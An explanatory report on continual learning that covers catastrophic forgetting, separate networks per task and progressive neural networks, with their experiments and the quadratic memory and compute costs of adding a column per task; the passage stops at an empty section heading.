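# Growing neural networks for continual learning: progressive networks, pruning and the cost of a model per task

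## Why networks forget, and the idea of separate weights for each task

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to train a model on a sequence of tasks, usually without free access to the data from earlier ones. A task is a dataset or environment with its own objective, which the model learns during one stretch of the sequence. For example, a model might learn to tell cats from dogs, and later cows from horses. Training an ordinary neural network on a second task tends to wipe out most of what it could do on the first, a loss called catastrophic forgetting. To avoid this, companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data, old and new, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi report in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), but this is expensive.

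One family of methods avoids forgetting by giving each task its own weights and leaving the weights of older tasks unchanged. This preserves performance on the old tasks, but every new task uses up weights. Much of the research on these methods concerns how many weights each task needs and whether new tasks benefit from what the network learned on old ones.

### How training on a second task undoes the first

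A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which uses simple arithmetic to turn one list of numbers into another. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that multiply the signals passing through it. Training combines the network's errors on some examples into a single number, the loss, and works out which direction to move each weight to lower it. All the weights then move a small step in those directions, which is called a gradient update.

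During training on task B the update is

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L_B(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the weights, η for the step size and ∇L_B for the slope of task B's loss. Task A's loss appears nowhere in the rule. Any weight that affects the loss on B will move, whether or not task A relied on it, and nothing pulls it back.

A network with a single weight w is enough to see this. Let the loss on task A be (w − 4)², which is lowest at w = 4, and the loss on task B be w², which is lowest at w = 0. With η = 0.25, each update halves the distance between w and the current task's best value. Training on A brings w to 4. Training on B then does the following:

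| Updates on task B | w | Loss on B | Loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 12.25 |
| many | 0 | 0 | 16 |

In this toy example, no single value of w suits both tasks, but real networks usually have enough weights to learn both. A network that forgets the first task when trained on the two in sequence learns both when training interleaves their examples, so a lack of capacity (too few weights to represent both tasks) does not explain the forgetting.

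With a second weight, training on one task after the other can miss a solution that works for both. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the target 4; task B has the input (1, 1) and the target 0. The weights (4, −4) solve both. Training on A from a start at zero gives (4, 0). The output on B is then 4 instead of 0, and since the gradient is the same for both weights, training on B lowers them equally until they reach (2, −2). This solves B, but the output on A drops from 4 to 2. Now suppose that w₁ stays fixed at 4 and only w₂ trains on B. Then w₂ goes to −4, and both tasks are solved. Keeping weights fixed during all further training is called freezing. The output on B still depends on the frozen w₁.

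Researchers did not expect forgetting to be so severe. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Three years later Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one, and then on 17 involving the number two. After a single round of training on the second set, the network no longer answered the first set properly. None of the fixes they tried, including adding hidden units and freezing some of the connections, worked well enough. The word "catastrophic" comes from their comparison with human memory, which degrades far more gently.

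Forgetting persists in large pretrained models, though its severity depends a good deal on the later training method. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) adapted a three-billion-weight language model to science questions. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, learned the new material faster than reinforcement learning, which trains on a reward, but did more damage to earlier abilities. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports an exception to this forgetting in large pretrained robot-control models, which forgot little when trained with reinforcement learning on one task after another, with no special protection. It examines three possible causes: the reinforcement-learning objective, the large pretrained model, and the use of LoRA adapters, which are small pairs of matrices trained on top of the model's frozen weights. It attributes the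 large model's contribution mainly to its size, because with so many weights, an update for one task is less likely to disturb another.

What a network loses is also less settled than the toy example suggests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the textbook account, in which new updates destroy the old knowledge and only retraining brings it back. In an image classification experiment, *One Adapter, One Pass* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2026) found instead that the internal features had improved during training but the final classifier was out of date. The experiment kept a pretrained model frozen and trained one small add-on module, an adapter, through ten tasks in turn. The classifier relied on stored statistics about each earlier task. Recomputing it on the data of all ten tasks raised accuracy by 2.2 points, to more than 2 points above that of an adapter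 frozen after the first task.

In language models, too, much of the damage seems to occur near the output. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traced it to the weights that score words rare in the new training text. Changing the optimiser for the output weights alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of the eight settings, but repairing the affected weights after training recovered less than 5%.

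### Stability, plasticity and the usual remedies

Freezing all of a network's weights would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent learning. Stability is the ability to keep old knowledge, plasticity is the ability to take in new knowledge, and a network with one shared set of weights has to trade one against the other. Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*, note that a network starting on its next task can do well on both, only one, or neither. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, describe a continuum from catastrophic forgetting to entrenchment, where patterns learned early become so fixed that later ones are barely learned. In their simulations, adding a constant of 0.1 to one term of the learning rule eliminated the disadvantage of late-learned items.

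There are three usual remedies. Regularisation methods add a penalty to the new task's loss that grows as weights important to old tasks move away from their old values. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Replay methods mix stored or generated examples of old tasks into the training on the new one. Parameter isolation, which the rest of this report covers, reserves some of the network's weights for particular tasks.

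In the one-weight example, the first two remedies can only find a compromise. Replaying task A in equal measure while learning B settles w at 2, which leaves a loss of 4 on each task, and a penalty of the same strength gives the same result. Isolation solves both tasks by keeping one weight at 4 and another at 0, but it needs a second weight. Frozen weights are perfectly stable and fresh ones fully plastic, yet the dilemma between stability and plasticity partly remains, because the outcome depends on how many fresh weights each new task gets and where they come from.

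### One network per task

The simplest form of isolation trains a complete, separate network for every task. Training on task 7 changes only network 7, so the results on tasks 1 to 6 cannot change. If the task of each input is known, only that task's network has to run, so running the system takes no more computation than running a single network. Storage grows in proportion to the number of tasks. With N weights per network, K tasks need K × N weights, so a hundred tasks with a billion-weight model need a hundred billion.

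The other drawback is that the networks learn nothing from each other. Forward transfer is the gain or loss on a new task from having learned earlier ones, as when a pianist picks up the violin faster than someone new to music would. Backward transfer is the change in performance on an earlier task from learning later ones, and it is called forgetting when the change is negative. Positive backward transfer, where later learning improves an old skill, has proved hard to get from neural networks. With one network per task, both forward and backward transfer are exactly zero, because each network is trained from scratch on its own task.

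Separate networks for each task look like a baseline that any serious method should beat, but for years many did not. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, compared methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which they split into ten tasks of ten classes each. Their "Separate Networks" baseline divided the weight budget of one ordinary network among ten small ones, on top of early layers that they had pretrained and frozen for every method. The small networks reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for plain training on one task after another and 78.8% for training on all the data at once. Only two of the eight continual-learning methods they ran on the same problem beat the small networks. They concluded that the field had been using too weak a baseline, and that separate networks are a more sensible lower bound.

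Ramesh and Chaudhari (2021), in *Model Zoo*, found much the same with a baseline called "Isolated". They split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks and trained a separate network of 0.12 million weights on each, 2.42 million in all. After a single pass through each task's data, these networks averaged 71.6% accuracy, against 62.3% for a replay method called A-GEM and 42.4% for EWC. The comparison is approximate, because the A-GEM and EWC figures come from earlier publications and the A-GEM result used a different grouping of the classes. With longer training the small networks reached 90.2%, compared with 91.9% for much larger separate networks totalling 54.8 million weights. The K networks can therefore be very small on a benchmark like this one.

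Part of the reason is that sharing weights between tasks can hurt performance. Ramesh and Chaudhari proved a bound showing that data from a dissimilar task can make a model of fixed size worse at the task of interest. They also trained single networks on growing sets of CIFAR-100 tasks, learning all the tasks in a set at once rather than in sequence. Training with other tasks helped accuracy on one task, outdoor man-made objects, up to the eleventh task. Accuracy then fell sharply when the twelfth was added, improved with the fourteenth and fell again with the seventeenth.

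Still, a separate network per task is wasteful when tasks have something in common, and copying becomes impractical once the network is large. Later methods keep the guarantee against forgetting and try to reduce these problems. Progressive networks still add a full sub-network for each task but let it use the frozen older ones, while PackNet fits several tasks into a single network by pruning weights a task doesn't need, freeing them for later tasks.

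### Whether the model is told which task it faces

The guarantee holds only if someone or something picks the right weights for each input. A task label identifies, at test time, the task an input belongs to, and van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias sort continual-learning problems by whether the model gets one. Their running example is Split MNIST, which divides images of the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each.

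In task-incremental learning, the model gets the task label, so it only has to decide, for instance, whether an image from the first task is a 0 or a 1. In domain-incremental learning, it gets no task label, but every task has the same possible answers, so the model can try to answer without identifying the task. In the digit example, it decides whether a digit is even or odd, whichever pair the digit came from. In class-incremental learning, there is no task label and each task brings new classes. The model has to choose among all ten digits, including telling a 1 from a 2, although it never saw the two together in training.

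Final accuracy on Split MNIST, in per cent, shows how much hangs on this:

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC (penalty on important weights) | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Replay of 100 stored images per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Separate small networks | 99.6 | cannot run | cannot run |
| Training on all tasks at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

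The 19.9% in the last column is almost exactly what a network would score by getting the two most recent digits right and every earlier one wrong. Separate networks have no entry in the last two columns because the method cannot choose among the five networks without a task label.

If a separate component guesses the task, accuracy depends on that guess. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, write the probability of the right class as the probability of the right task times the probability of the right class given that task. If each network is right on 95% of its own images and the guesser picks the right network 75% of the time, overall accuracy is around 71%, assuming that the two kinds of error are independent. Kim and colleagues proved that doing both parts well is necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental learning, so a method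 must identify tasks well even if it has no separate component for doing so. This is hard to learn because a network for cats and dogs has to signal that a cow is outside its task without ever having trained on one.

Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues (2026) ran into this with chest X-rays in *CARL-CXR*. They gave each of two large public collections its own adapter and classifier on top of a frozen image model, then froze those parts too. A small selector network, shared by both collections, chose between the two paths and sent 75.0% of the test images down the right one. Averaged over the two collections, so that the larger does not dominate, the figure was 65.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Diagnostic performance on the first collection fell from 0.752 to 0.740 after the second was added, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The selector had changed in that time, but the first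 adapter and classifier had not. The drop is small probably because both collections use the same 14 findings, so an image on the wrong path still gets a usable answer. That makes this close to a domain-incremental problem. If the two collections had used different labels, every image sent down the wrong path would have been misdiagnosed.

Researchers disagree about how often a task label is available in practice. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, consider it often impractical to guarantee one, so they concentrate on class-incremental learning. But many systems already have a label. For example, a robot's operator knows which job the robot is doing, and a hospital knows which scanner took the picture. Without a label, separate weights also need tasks that differ clearly from each other. Dopico-Castro and colleagues tested this on 50 image classes from five visually distinct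 domains. When each task covered a single domain, a method with one adapter per task did well. As they mixed more domains into each task, that method's accuracy fell by 8.6 points, while the accuracy of a single shared adapter with an up-to-date classifier fell by only 0.6.

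## Progressive neural networks: a frozen column for each task

When each task has a separate network, training one doesn't change the others, but each has to learn from scratch. Progressive neural networks also give each task a complete sub-network, called a column, but each new column can use the features that older columns have learned. Andrei Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the design in 2016 and tested it on video games.

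### Building the network one column at a time

Column 1 is an ordinary neural network. It starts from random weights and trains on task 1 until its performance levels off. After that, all of its weights stay frozen.

Task 2 gets a new column, again with random starting weights. A layer in column 2 receives features (output numbers) from the layer below it in its own column and from the corresponding layer in column 1. The trainable weights that bring in column 1's features are called lateral connections. Column 3 receives features from columns 1 and 2 in the same way, and so on for later tasks.

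For layer i of column k, the calculation is

h_i^(k) = f( W_i^(k) h_{i−1}^(k) + Σ_{j<k} U_i^(k:j) h_{i−1}^(j) )

where h_i^(k) is the layer's list of features, W_i^(k) holds the column's own weights, and U_i^(k:j) holds the lateral connections from column j to column k. The function f replaces negative numbers with zero. Training on task k changes only the W and U matrices of column k.

A tiny example shows what the lateral connections can do. Suppose the input is a single number x and each column has one hidden unit. Task 1 asks for 2x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Column 1 solves it with the feature max(0, x) and an output weight of 2. Task 2 asks for the size of x regardless of its sign, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. A network with one hidden unit cannot do this, because its output is always flat on one side. Column 2 can, by learning max(0, −x) and adding the feature of column 1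 to it:

| Input x | Feature of column 1 | Feature of column 2 | Output for task 1 | Output for task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The equation also shows why the old outputs cannot change. The sum runs only over columns older than k, so the features of column 1 depend only on the input and that column's own frozen weights. The same input therefore gives the same output, however many columns are added.

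The guarantee against forgetting needs both frozen columns and one-way connections. If column 2 fed its features back into column 1, training column 2 would alter the outputs for task 1 even with column 1's weights fixed. If the connections ran one way but column 1 stayed trainable, the gradient of task 2's loss would pass back through the lateral connections and change column 1's weights. With both in place, learning new tasks leaves performance on old ones unchanged, so backward transfer is exactly zero. Running column k requires the features of every older column, so later tasks need more computation, and a task label is still needed to select which column's output to use.

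Freezing features and building on them is older than progressive networks. Fahlman and Lebiere, in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, grew a network one hidden unit at a time, froze each unit's input weights once it was in place, and connected every new unit to all earlier ones. They did this mainly to speed up training, since units that all change at once disrupt each other's learning. Block-modular networks later added blocks of new units to an already trained network so that a new task could reuse it. McCaffary (2021), in *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, also counts CHILD as a precursor. This reinforcement-learning system from the 1990s added units as it went through nine increasingly hard tasks, and could still perform the first one at the end.

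### Lateral adapters

Adding up raw features from many columns causes a practical problem, because features in different columns can have very different scales. The full design therefore passes the old features through a small extra layer, the lateral adapter, before they reach the new column:

h_i^(k) = f( W_i^(k) h_{i−1}^(k) + U_i^(k) f( V_i^(k) α_{i−1}^(<k) h_{i−1}^(<k) ) )

The calculation starts on the right with h_{i−1}^(<k), the features of all older columns at layer i−1 joined into one vector. The learned scalar α, which starts at a small random value, rescales this vector. The matrix V then projects it onto a shorter vector, f sets negative values to zero, and U connects the result to the new layer.

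If three older columns have 100 features each at some layer, the joined list has 300 entries, which V can compress to 100. With nine older columns, V could still compress the 900 entries to 100, so U does not have to grow. In layers that process images, V is a 1×1 convolution, which combines the feature maps at each position without mixing neighbouring positions.

The second f makes the adapter more flexible than a weighted sum. For instance, it can produce a signal only when a feature from column 1 exceeds one from column 2. The scalar, the projection and the connections belong to the new column, so training them does not change the old columns.

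### The game experiments of 2016

The original experiments used reinforcement learning. Each column took screen images as input and output a probability for every possible action. Reinforcement learning is a demanding test of transfer because the agent (the network playing the game) gathers its own training data, so an agent that plays badly gets few rewards and has little to learn from.

The experiments covered three domains. One consisted of variants of the game Pong with altered images, such as added noise, a white background or a flipped picture, so the tasks were clearly related. In another, the first column learned the Atari game Pong, River Raid or Seaquest, and the next column learned one of twelve other Atari games, which often had quite different images, controls and strategies. The last was a set of 3D mazes in which the agent collected good items and avoided bad ones.

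The DeepMind team compared progressive networks with four baselines:

- a single column trained from scratch on the new task
- a column trained on the old task, with only its output layer retrained on the new one
- a column trained on the old task, with all its weights then trained further on the new one (full fine-tuning)
- a two-column progressive network whose first column had random weights, frozen without any training

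The random column tests whether the gain comes from learned features or just from having extra units.

The score was the area under the learning curve, which increases with both faster learning and better final play. The team expressed it as a percentage of the score from training from scratch, so 100 means no transfer and 200 means twice the area. For each setup, they did 25 runs with different random seeds and training settings, and averaged the best three. This average shows what a method can reach with tuning, but it is a poor guide to a typical run and may favour methods with erratic results.

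| Domain | Two columns, mean | Full fine-tuning, mean | Two columns, median | Full fine-tuning, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong variants | 209 | 181 | 169 | 160 |
| Atari games | 132 | 133 | 112 | 110 |
| 3D mazes | 491 | 235 | 115 | 112 |

A two-column progressive network had a higher median score than full fine-tuning, by 9 points on Pong, 2 on Atari and 3 in the mazes. These margins are small, but fine-tuning overwrites the weights used for the old task, while the progressive network can still perform that task exactly as before. For anyone who needs both tasks, matching fine-tuning is already a gain. Retraining only the output layer usually gave lower scores than starting from scratch. Replacing the trained frozen column with a random one lowered the score in all three domains, so the learned features mattered.

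In the mazes, the mean score of 491 is more than twice that of fine-tuning. A few very large values can raise a mean this far above the median. Five invented scores of 100, 110, 115, 130 and 2,000, for example, have the same mean (491) and median (115) as the real results. Ratios can easily get that large when an agent trained from scratch barely learns the task, because the score then divides by a number close to zero. The team took the gap as a sign that progressive networks exploit transfer better when the old and new tasks are compatible. That is plausible, but the typical maze task gained only about 15% over training from scratch, and fine-tuning achieved nearly as much.

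On Atari, progressive networks showed positive transfer for eight of the twelve target games and negative transfer for two. Old features can steer a new column's learning in a bad direction, even though the column has as many weights of its own as a network trained from scratch and training could set all the lateral connections to zero. *Progressive Neural Networks* also introduces a way to measure how much a new column depends on the old features.

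### Measuring where transfer happens

The measure is Average Fisher Sensitivity (AFS). It estimates how strongly the agent's choice of action depends on each feature in each column. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s. For feature m in layer i of column k, the sensitivity is

F_i^(k)(m) = average of ( ∂ log π(a|s) / ∂ĥ_i^(k)(m) )²

where ĥ is the feature after rescaling, so that features from different columns are comparable, and the average runs over the situations and actions that the agent meets in play. A large value means that a small change in the feature would shift the action probabilities a lot. The AFS score is the column's share of the total:

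AFS(i, k, m) = F_i^(k)(m) / Σ_j F_i^(j)(m)

For example, if the sensitivity at some layer is 0.6 in column 1 and 0.2 in column 2, the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. A score close to 1 for column 1 would mean the new policy relies almost entirely on old features at that layer. The team also used a cruder check, adding random noise to one part of the network and measuring how far the game score drops.

The results on the Pong variants made intuitive sense. When the network moved from normal Pong to a horizontally flipped version, it reused the old image-processing layers but had to relearn the layer above them, since the ball and paddles were in different places. When it moved from normal to noisy Pong, it needed new filters in the first layer because the old ones did not work on noisy images. When it moved from noisy to normal Pong, the old filters were good enough.

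On Atari, transfer was best when the new column supplemented the old features with features of its own. It was worst when the new column relied wholly on the old vision layers and learned no new visual features. The team suggested that old features may lead training quickly to a mediocre solution that is hard to leave, or may support play just good enough that the agent stops finding better strategies. Either would explain how old columns can hurt a network that could in principle ignore them. The AFS scores cannot show whether heavy dependence on old vision layers causes poor learning in the new column or results from it, because they describe the network after training.

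### From a simulated robot arm to a real one

Later in 2016, *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets* (Rusu, Večerík et al.) applied the design to a task that was impractical to learn from scratch on a real robot. A robot arm had to move its palm to within 10 cm of a target, using only a camera image and a reward for being close enough. In simulation this took about 50 million steps, which a computer cluster completed in a day. On the real arm, the same training would have taken 53 days of continuous running.

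Column 1 was trained in simulation and column 2 on the real arm. Column 2 could draw on the features of column 1, so it was made much smaller. It had 37,000 weights, including the lateral connections, compared with 299,000 in column 1. Wider second columns did not learn faster.

They also changed how column 2 starts. With random output weights, the arm would move at random and almost never earn a reward. The output layer of column 2 computes

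output^(2) = W_out^(2) h^(2) + U_out h^(1)

where h^(1) and h^(2) are the last hidden features of the two columns. Rusu and colleagues set W_out^(2) to zero and copied the output weights of column 1 into U_out. At the start, column 2 therefore produces exactly the same actions as column 1, and training improves on them from there. The copied weights belong to column 2, so changing them does not affect column 1.

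After about four hours on the real arm, the progressive network scored 34 points per episode, where anything over 30 counts as good performance. Networks trained from scratch earned no reward. Fine-tuning the column trained in simulation gave a lower score than the progressive network.

To test how reliable this advantage was, Rusu and colleagues went back to simulation and made small or large changes to the colours or the camera angle. For each change they trained 300 networks with different random seeds and training settings. Progressive networks scored higher than fine-tuned ones and depended less on the choice of settings. This is better evidence than the Atari averages in one respect, because it covers all the runs, not only the best three.

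Columns can also take different inputs. In a further experiment, the second column received readings from the arm's joints as well as the camera image. Plain fine-tuning cannot add this input to a camera-only network.

### What happens when the old features fit badly

The real and simulated arms looked much alike. In *Evaluating the Perception, Understanding, and Forgetting of Progressive Neural Networks*, Güitta-López, Boal and López-López (2026) tested what happens when the scenes differ more. They used a simulated industrial arm that had to reach a red cube, and kept both columns in simulation so that they could control every difference. Column 1 reached the cube in all 1,000 test episodes. They then recoloured the scene and tested column 1 again without further training. Finally, they added a second, much smaller column and trained it in the new scene.

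| Change to the scene | Column 1 in the new scene | Column 2 in the new scene, after training | Training steps to that result | Column 2 in the original scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cube | 78.8% | 99.0% | 1.6 million | 83.7% |
| White ground and sky | 69.8% | 94.7% | 5.65 million | 80.9% |
| Blue cube | 49.7% | 85.6% | 10.65 million | 99.8% |

The worse column 1 performed on the new scene, the longer column 2 took to learn and the lower its final accuracy was. The blue cube was the hardest, probably because column 1 had trained on a red cube and a mostly orange arm. Its image filters had received hardly any useful signal from the blue channel, so they passed little information to column 2. This fits the Atari finding that old vision layers can be a poor basis for a new task.

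Güitta-López and colleagues compared the new columns with the original training of column 1 in the original scene, and did not train a network from scratch in each recoloured scene. The comparison may therefore partly reflect how hard each scene is, since a blue cube may be harder to see against a green floor. They also list a single random seed for training, and reinforcement learning results can vary widely between runs.

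The drops to 83.7% and 80.9% in the last column of the table reflect column 2's performance on a task it never trained on. Güitta-López and colleagues describe them as partial forgetting, but column 1 is frozen and still reaches the red cube every time. The drops matter when no task label is available, because an operator who always used the newest column would lose accuracy on the original scene, even though column 1 still solved it perfectly.

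The blue-cube column did better in the original scene than in its own. Güitta-López and colleagues suggest that it relied more on its lateral connections than on its own weights, while the other two columns had learned their new scenes well, but with features that no longer suited the old one. They repeated the test with a simpler design that had no recurrent layer, which carries information from one time step to the next. These columns reached only 27.5% to 56.7% on their own tasks, which is too low for the test to reveal much about retention.

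### Columns for data that drift

Tasks in games and robotics have clear boundaries, but many data streams, such as sensor readings, arrive one point at a time and may change in character over time, which is called concept drift. In *cPNN*, Giannini, Ziffer and Della Valle (2023) treated each stable period of a stream as a task and added a column whenever a new period began. The columns were recurrent networks, which suit data whose order matters. Each column received lateral connections only from the one before it, which limits the number of lateral weights.

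They compared this design with two simpler ones, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the lateral connections from that of the extra columns. One was a single network that kept training through every change. The other added a new column each time but had no lateral connections, so every column started from scratch. The data were synthetic streams of points with two features, which the networks had to sort into two classes.

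The clearest results came when the classes swapped labels and everything else stayed the same. For the harder of the two class boundaries, accuracy developed as follows, averaged over ten repetitions:

| Period after the swap | Progressive columns | One network, trained on | Columns without lateral connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 batches | 86.4% | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| After 100 batches | 92.7% | 88.3% | 83.4% |

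The single network started with a solution that was exactly wrong and had to unlearn it. The columns without lateral connections had to relearn the boundary from scratch. A progressive column could reuse the existing features and only had to reverse their meaning, which is probably why it adapted fastest, though Giannini and colleagues did not examine the weights to confirm this.

The advantage was mostly speed. When the shape of the boundary changed, the progressive columns usually led at first, but in one of these streams the single network overtook them after 100 batches, with 89.7% against 87.7%. In doing so it lost the earlier boundary, which the frozen columns kept. The method also depended on a label marking each change as it happened, and the changes were all abrupt. Data from a real sensor has no such labels and may drift gradually, so a practical system would have to detect changes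 itself and decide when a new column is worth adding.

*MAcPNN* (Giannini and Della Valle, 2024) extends the method to a network of small devices that each learn from their own stream. After a drift, a device requests copies of the other devices' models, tries them alongside its own on the next few batches, and keeps whichever performs best. Because devices communicate only after a drift, they exchange far less data than in the usual joint training schemes, which share updates every round. Borrowing models improved performance in experiments on synthetic and real streams.

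Small devices also have little memory, but they can store frozen weights with less precision because those weights need no more training. Giannini and Della Valle converted each column to 8-bit integers before freezing it. After ten periods the whole network used 35% as much memory as the uncompressed version, but it still grew by one column with every change in the data.

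## What a column per task costs in memory and compute

A progressive network adds a column for every task, so its units grow linearly with the number of tasks, but its weights grow quadratically. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the units and roughly quadruples the weights. *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the design, gives both growth rates in an appendix. Sodhani and colleagues and *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) instead describe the parameters (another word for weights) as growing linearly, which is true only of the units.

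### Why the weights grow quadratically

Weights belong to connections, and each new column connects to all the older ones. Suppose that every column has the same layer sizes and P weights of its own. The lateral connections from one old column link as many features to as many units as the new column's own weights do, so they cost about P weights as well. Column 1 has P weights, column 2 has 2P and column k has kP. The total for K tasks is

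P + 2P + … + KP = P · K(K+1)/2

Separate networks would need K · P, so the progressive network is (K+1)/2 times as large. With P = 30,000, the totals are:

| Tasks | Separate networks | Progressive network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 90,000 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 300,000 | 1.65 million | 5.5 |
| 100 | 3 million | 151.5 million | 50.5 |

The quadratic term comes from connecting every column to every older one. The columns for drifting data streams in the previous section take input only from the column just before them, so each column after the first has 2P weights. A hundred columns would have 5.97 million weights in total.

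Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato (2020), in *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors*, trained both designs on the same sequences of image classification tasks, so their memory figures can serve as a check on the formula:

| Sequence | Tasks | Separate networks | Progressive network | Measured ratio | (K+1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated datasets | 5 | 12.2 MB | 36.5 MB | 3.0 | 3 |
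| Five datasets, then the first again with less data | 6 | 14.6 MB | 51.1 MB | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 10 | 24.4 MB | 133.8 MB | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Permuted MNIST | 10 | 71.8 MB | 253.8 MB | 3.5 | 5.5 |

On Permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels of digit images in its own way, a progressive network uses less memory than the formula predicts because the first layer of each column receives only the input and has no lateral connections. That layer holds 785,000 of the 1.8 million weights in the network used for this benchmark. Counting lateral connections only for the other layers gives 253.8 MB, which matches the measured figure.

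Veniat and colleagues also ran a sequence of 100 tasks, on which separate networks took 243.7 MB. By the formula, a progressive network would take about 12.3 GB. Their results for this sequence include only the methods they could train without running out of memory, and progressive networks are not among them.

### What the lateral adapters save

These calculations assume direct lateral connections, but the full design passes the old features through lateral adapters. In an adapter, the matrix V compresses the old features and has weights for every one of them, so it widens with each column, while the matrix U stays the same size. Rusu and colleagues state that the adapters keep the number of lateral weights on the same order as the size of the first column, but the matrix sizes they give don't support this for long sequences.

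The second convolutional layer of their Atari network is a good example. It turns 12 feature maps into 12 new ones, using filters that cover 4×4 positions. A direct connection from one old column takes 12 × 12 × 16 = 2,304 weights, as many as the layer has of its own. With an adapter, V is a 1×1 convolution and takes only 12 × 12 = 144 weights per old column, while U takes 2,304 weights once. The lateral weights entering this layer are then:

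| New column | Old columns | Direct connections | With an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2,304 | 2,448 |
| 4 | 3 | 6,912 | 2,736 |
| 10 | 9 | 20,736 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 99 | 228,096 | 16,560 |

With the adapter, each additional old column adds a sixteenth as many weights, but each new column still needs more weights than the last, so the total still grows quadratically with the number of columns. At column 17, V alone has as many weights as the layer. The Atari experiments stopped at four columns, where the statement about the adapters roughly holds for this layer.

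The saving comes entirely from using smaller filters, since a 1×1 filter has one weight and a 4×4 filter has 16. Fully connected layers have no filters to shrink. With 100 units per layer and nine old columns, direct connections take 900 × 100 = 90,000 weights. A V that compresses the 900 features to 100 also takes 90,000, and U adds 10,000. Compressing to fewer features would help, but V would still grow with each new column.

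### Storing, training and running the network

A single figure for size hides costs that arise at different times. *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (2018) proposes separate measures for the size of the model, the stored samples and the amount of computation. The differences are large for a progressive network. With ten tasks, direct lateral connections and P = 30,000, the counts are:

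| Cost | Ten separate networks | Progressive network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in storage | 300,000 | 1,650,000 |
| Weights that train during task 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Weights that take part in running task 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Weights that take part in running task 10 | 30,000 | 1,650,000 |

Running task k takes column k, all the older columns and the connections between them, or P · k(k+1)/2 weights. Task 10 therefore takes 55 times as much compute as a separate network, and the average over all ten tasks is 22 times. Old columns also have to stay in memory after their tasks are retired, because later columns use their features. With separate networks, an operator could delete the network for a retired task.

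Running time may grow more slowly than the arithmetic, because a graphics processor can work on the same layer of many columns at once. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) compares the running time of progressive networks with hundreds of columns to that of its own design, whose storage grows linearly because its modules pass on only their outputs. The arithmetic grows quadratically in both, but the running time of the progressive network rose much more steeply. The slowest network in the test, presumably the largest progressive one, took about 1.5 seconds per decision, which would be too slow to control most robots.

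During training, each trainable weight also needs a gradient and, with a common optimiser such as Adam, two running averages. At task 10 this adds 900,000 numbers to the 1.65 million stored weights, while a separate network needs 90,000 on top of its 30,000. Frozen weights don't need these extra numbers, but every training example still has to pass through all the old columns. If each task trains for the same number of steps, the total computation for these passes grows with the cube of the number of tasks. On Split CIFAR-100, Veniat and colleagues counted 9,889 trillion operations for training the progressive network and 1,327 trillion for the separate networks. The ratio of 7.5 also depends on how long each model trained, since they stopped training on each task once accuracy no longer improved.

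Methods that keep a single network of fixed size can also use a lot of memory, because many of them store other data besides the weights. The original version of EWC keeps an old value and an importance value for every weight and every task. On Split CIFAR-100 it took 51.0 MB during training, twice as much as ten separate networks. A variant that keeps one running set of these values took 7.3 MB. A deployed copy that no longer learns can drop these values and run on 2.4 MB. GEM stores one gradient per earlier task, so its memory grows linearly with the number of tasks although its network stays the same size. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared methods on ten radar classification tasks and reports 182.8 MB for GEM and 29.6 MB for the lightest method.

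Replay data can take up far more memory than the network. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) puts 20,000 stored ImageNet images at about 3,010 MB. The ResNet-18 image classifier in that comparison takes roughly 47 MB, so the images need as much space as about 64 copies of the network. Li and colleagues object that researchers often compare methods on accuracy alone, as if stored images, features and weights were interchangeable or took up no memory.

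Whether memory or compute matters more depends on where the model runs. *Continual Learning* (2023) reviewed 77 papers from four major conferences and found that nearly all limit the amount of stored data, while far fewer limit computation. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) argues that the practical constraints are the reverse, because storage is cheap and GPU time is the bottleneck when training large models. By that standard, the 133.8 MB of a ten-task progressive network is trivial, and the main problem is having to run every old column for each input. On a small sensor or robot, memory may matter just as much.

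### Linear growth with a small slope

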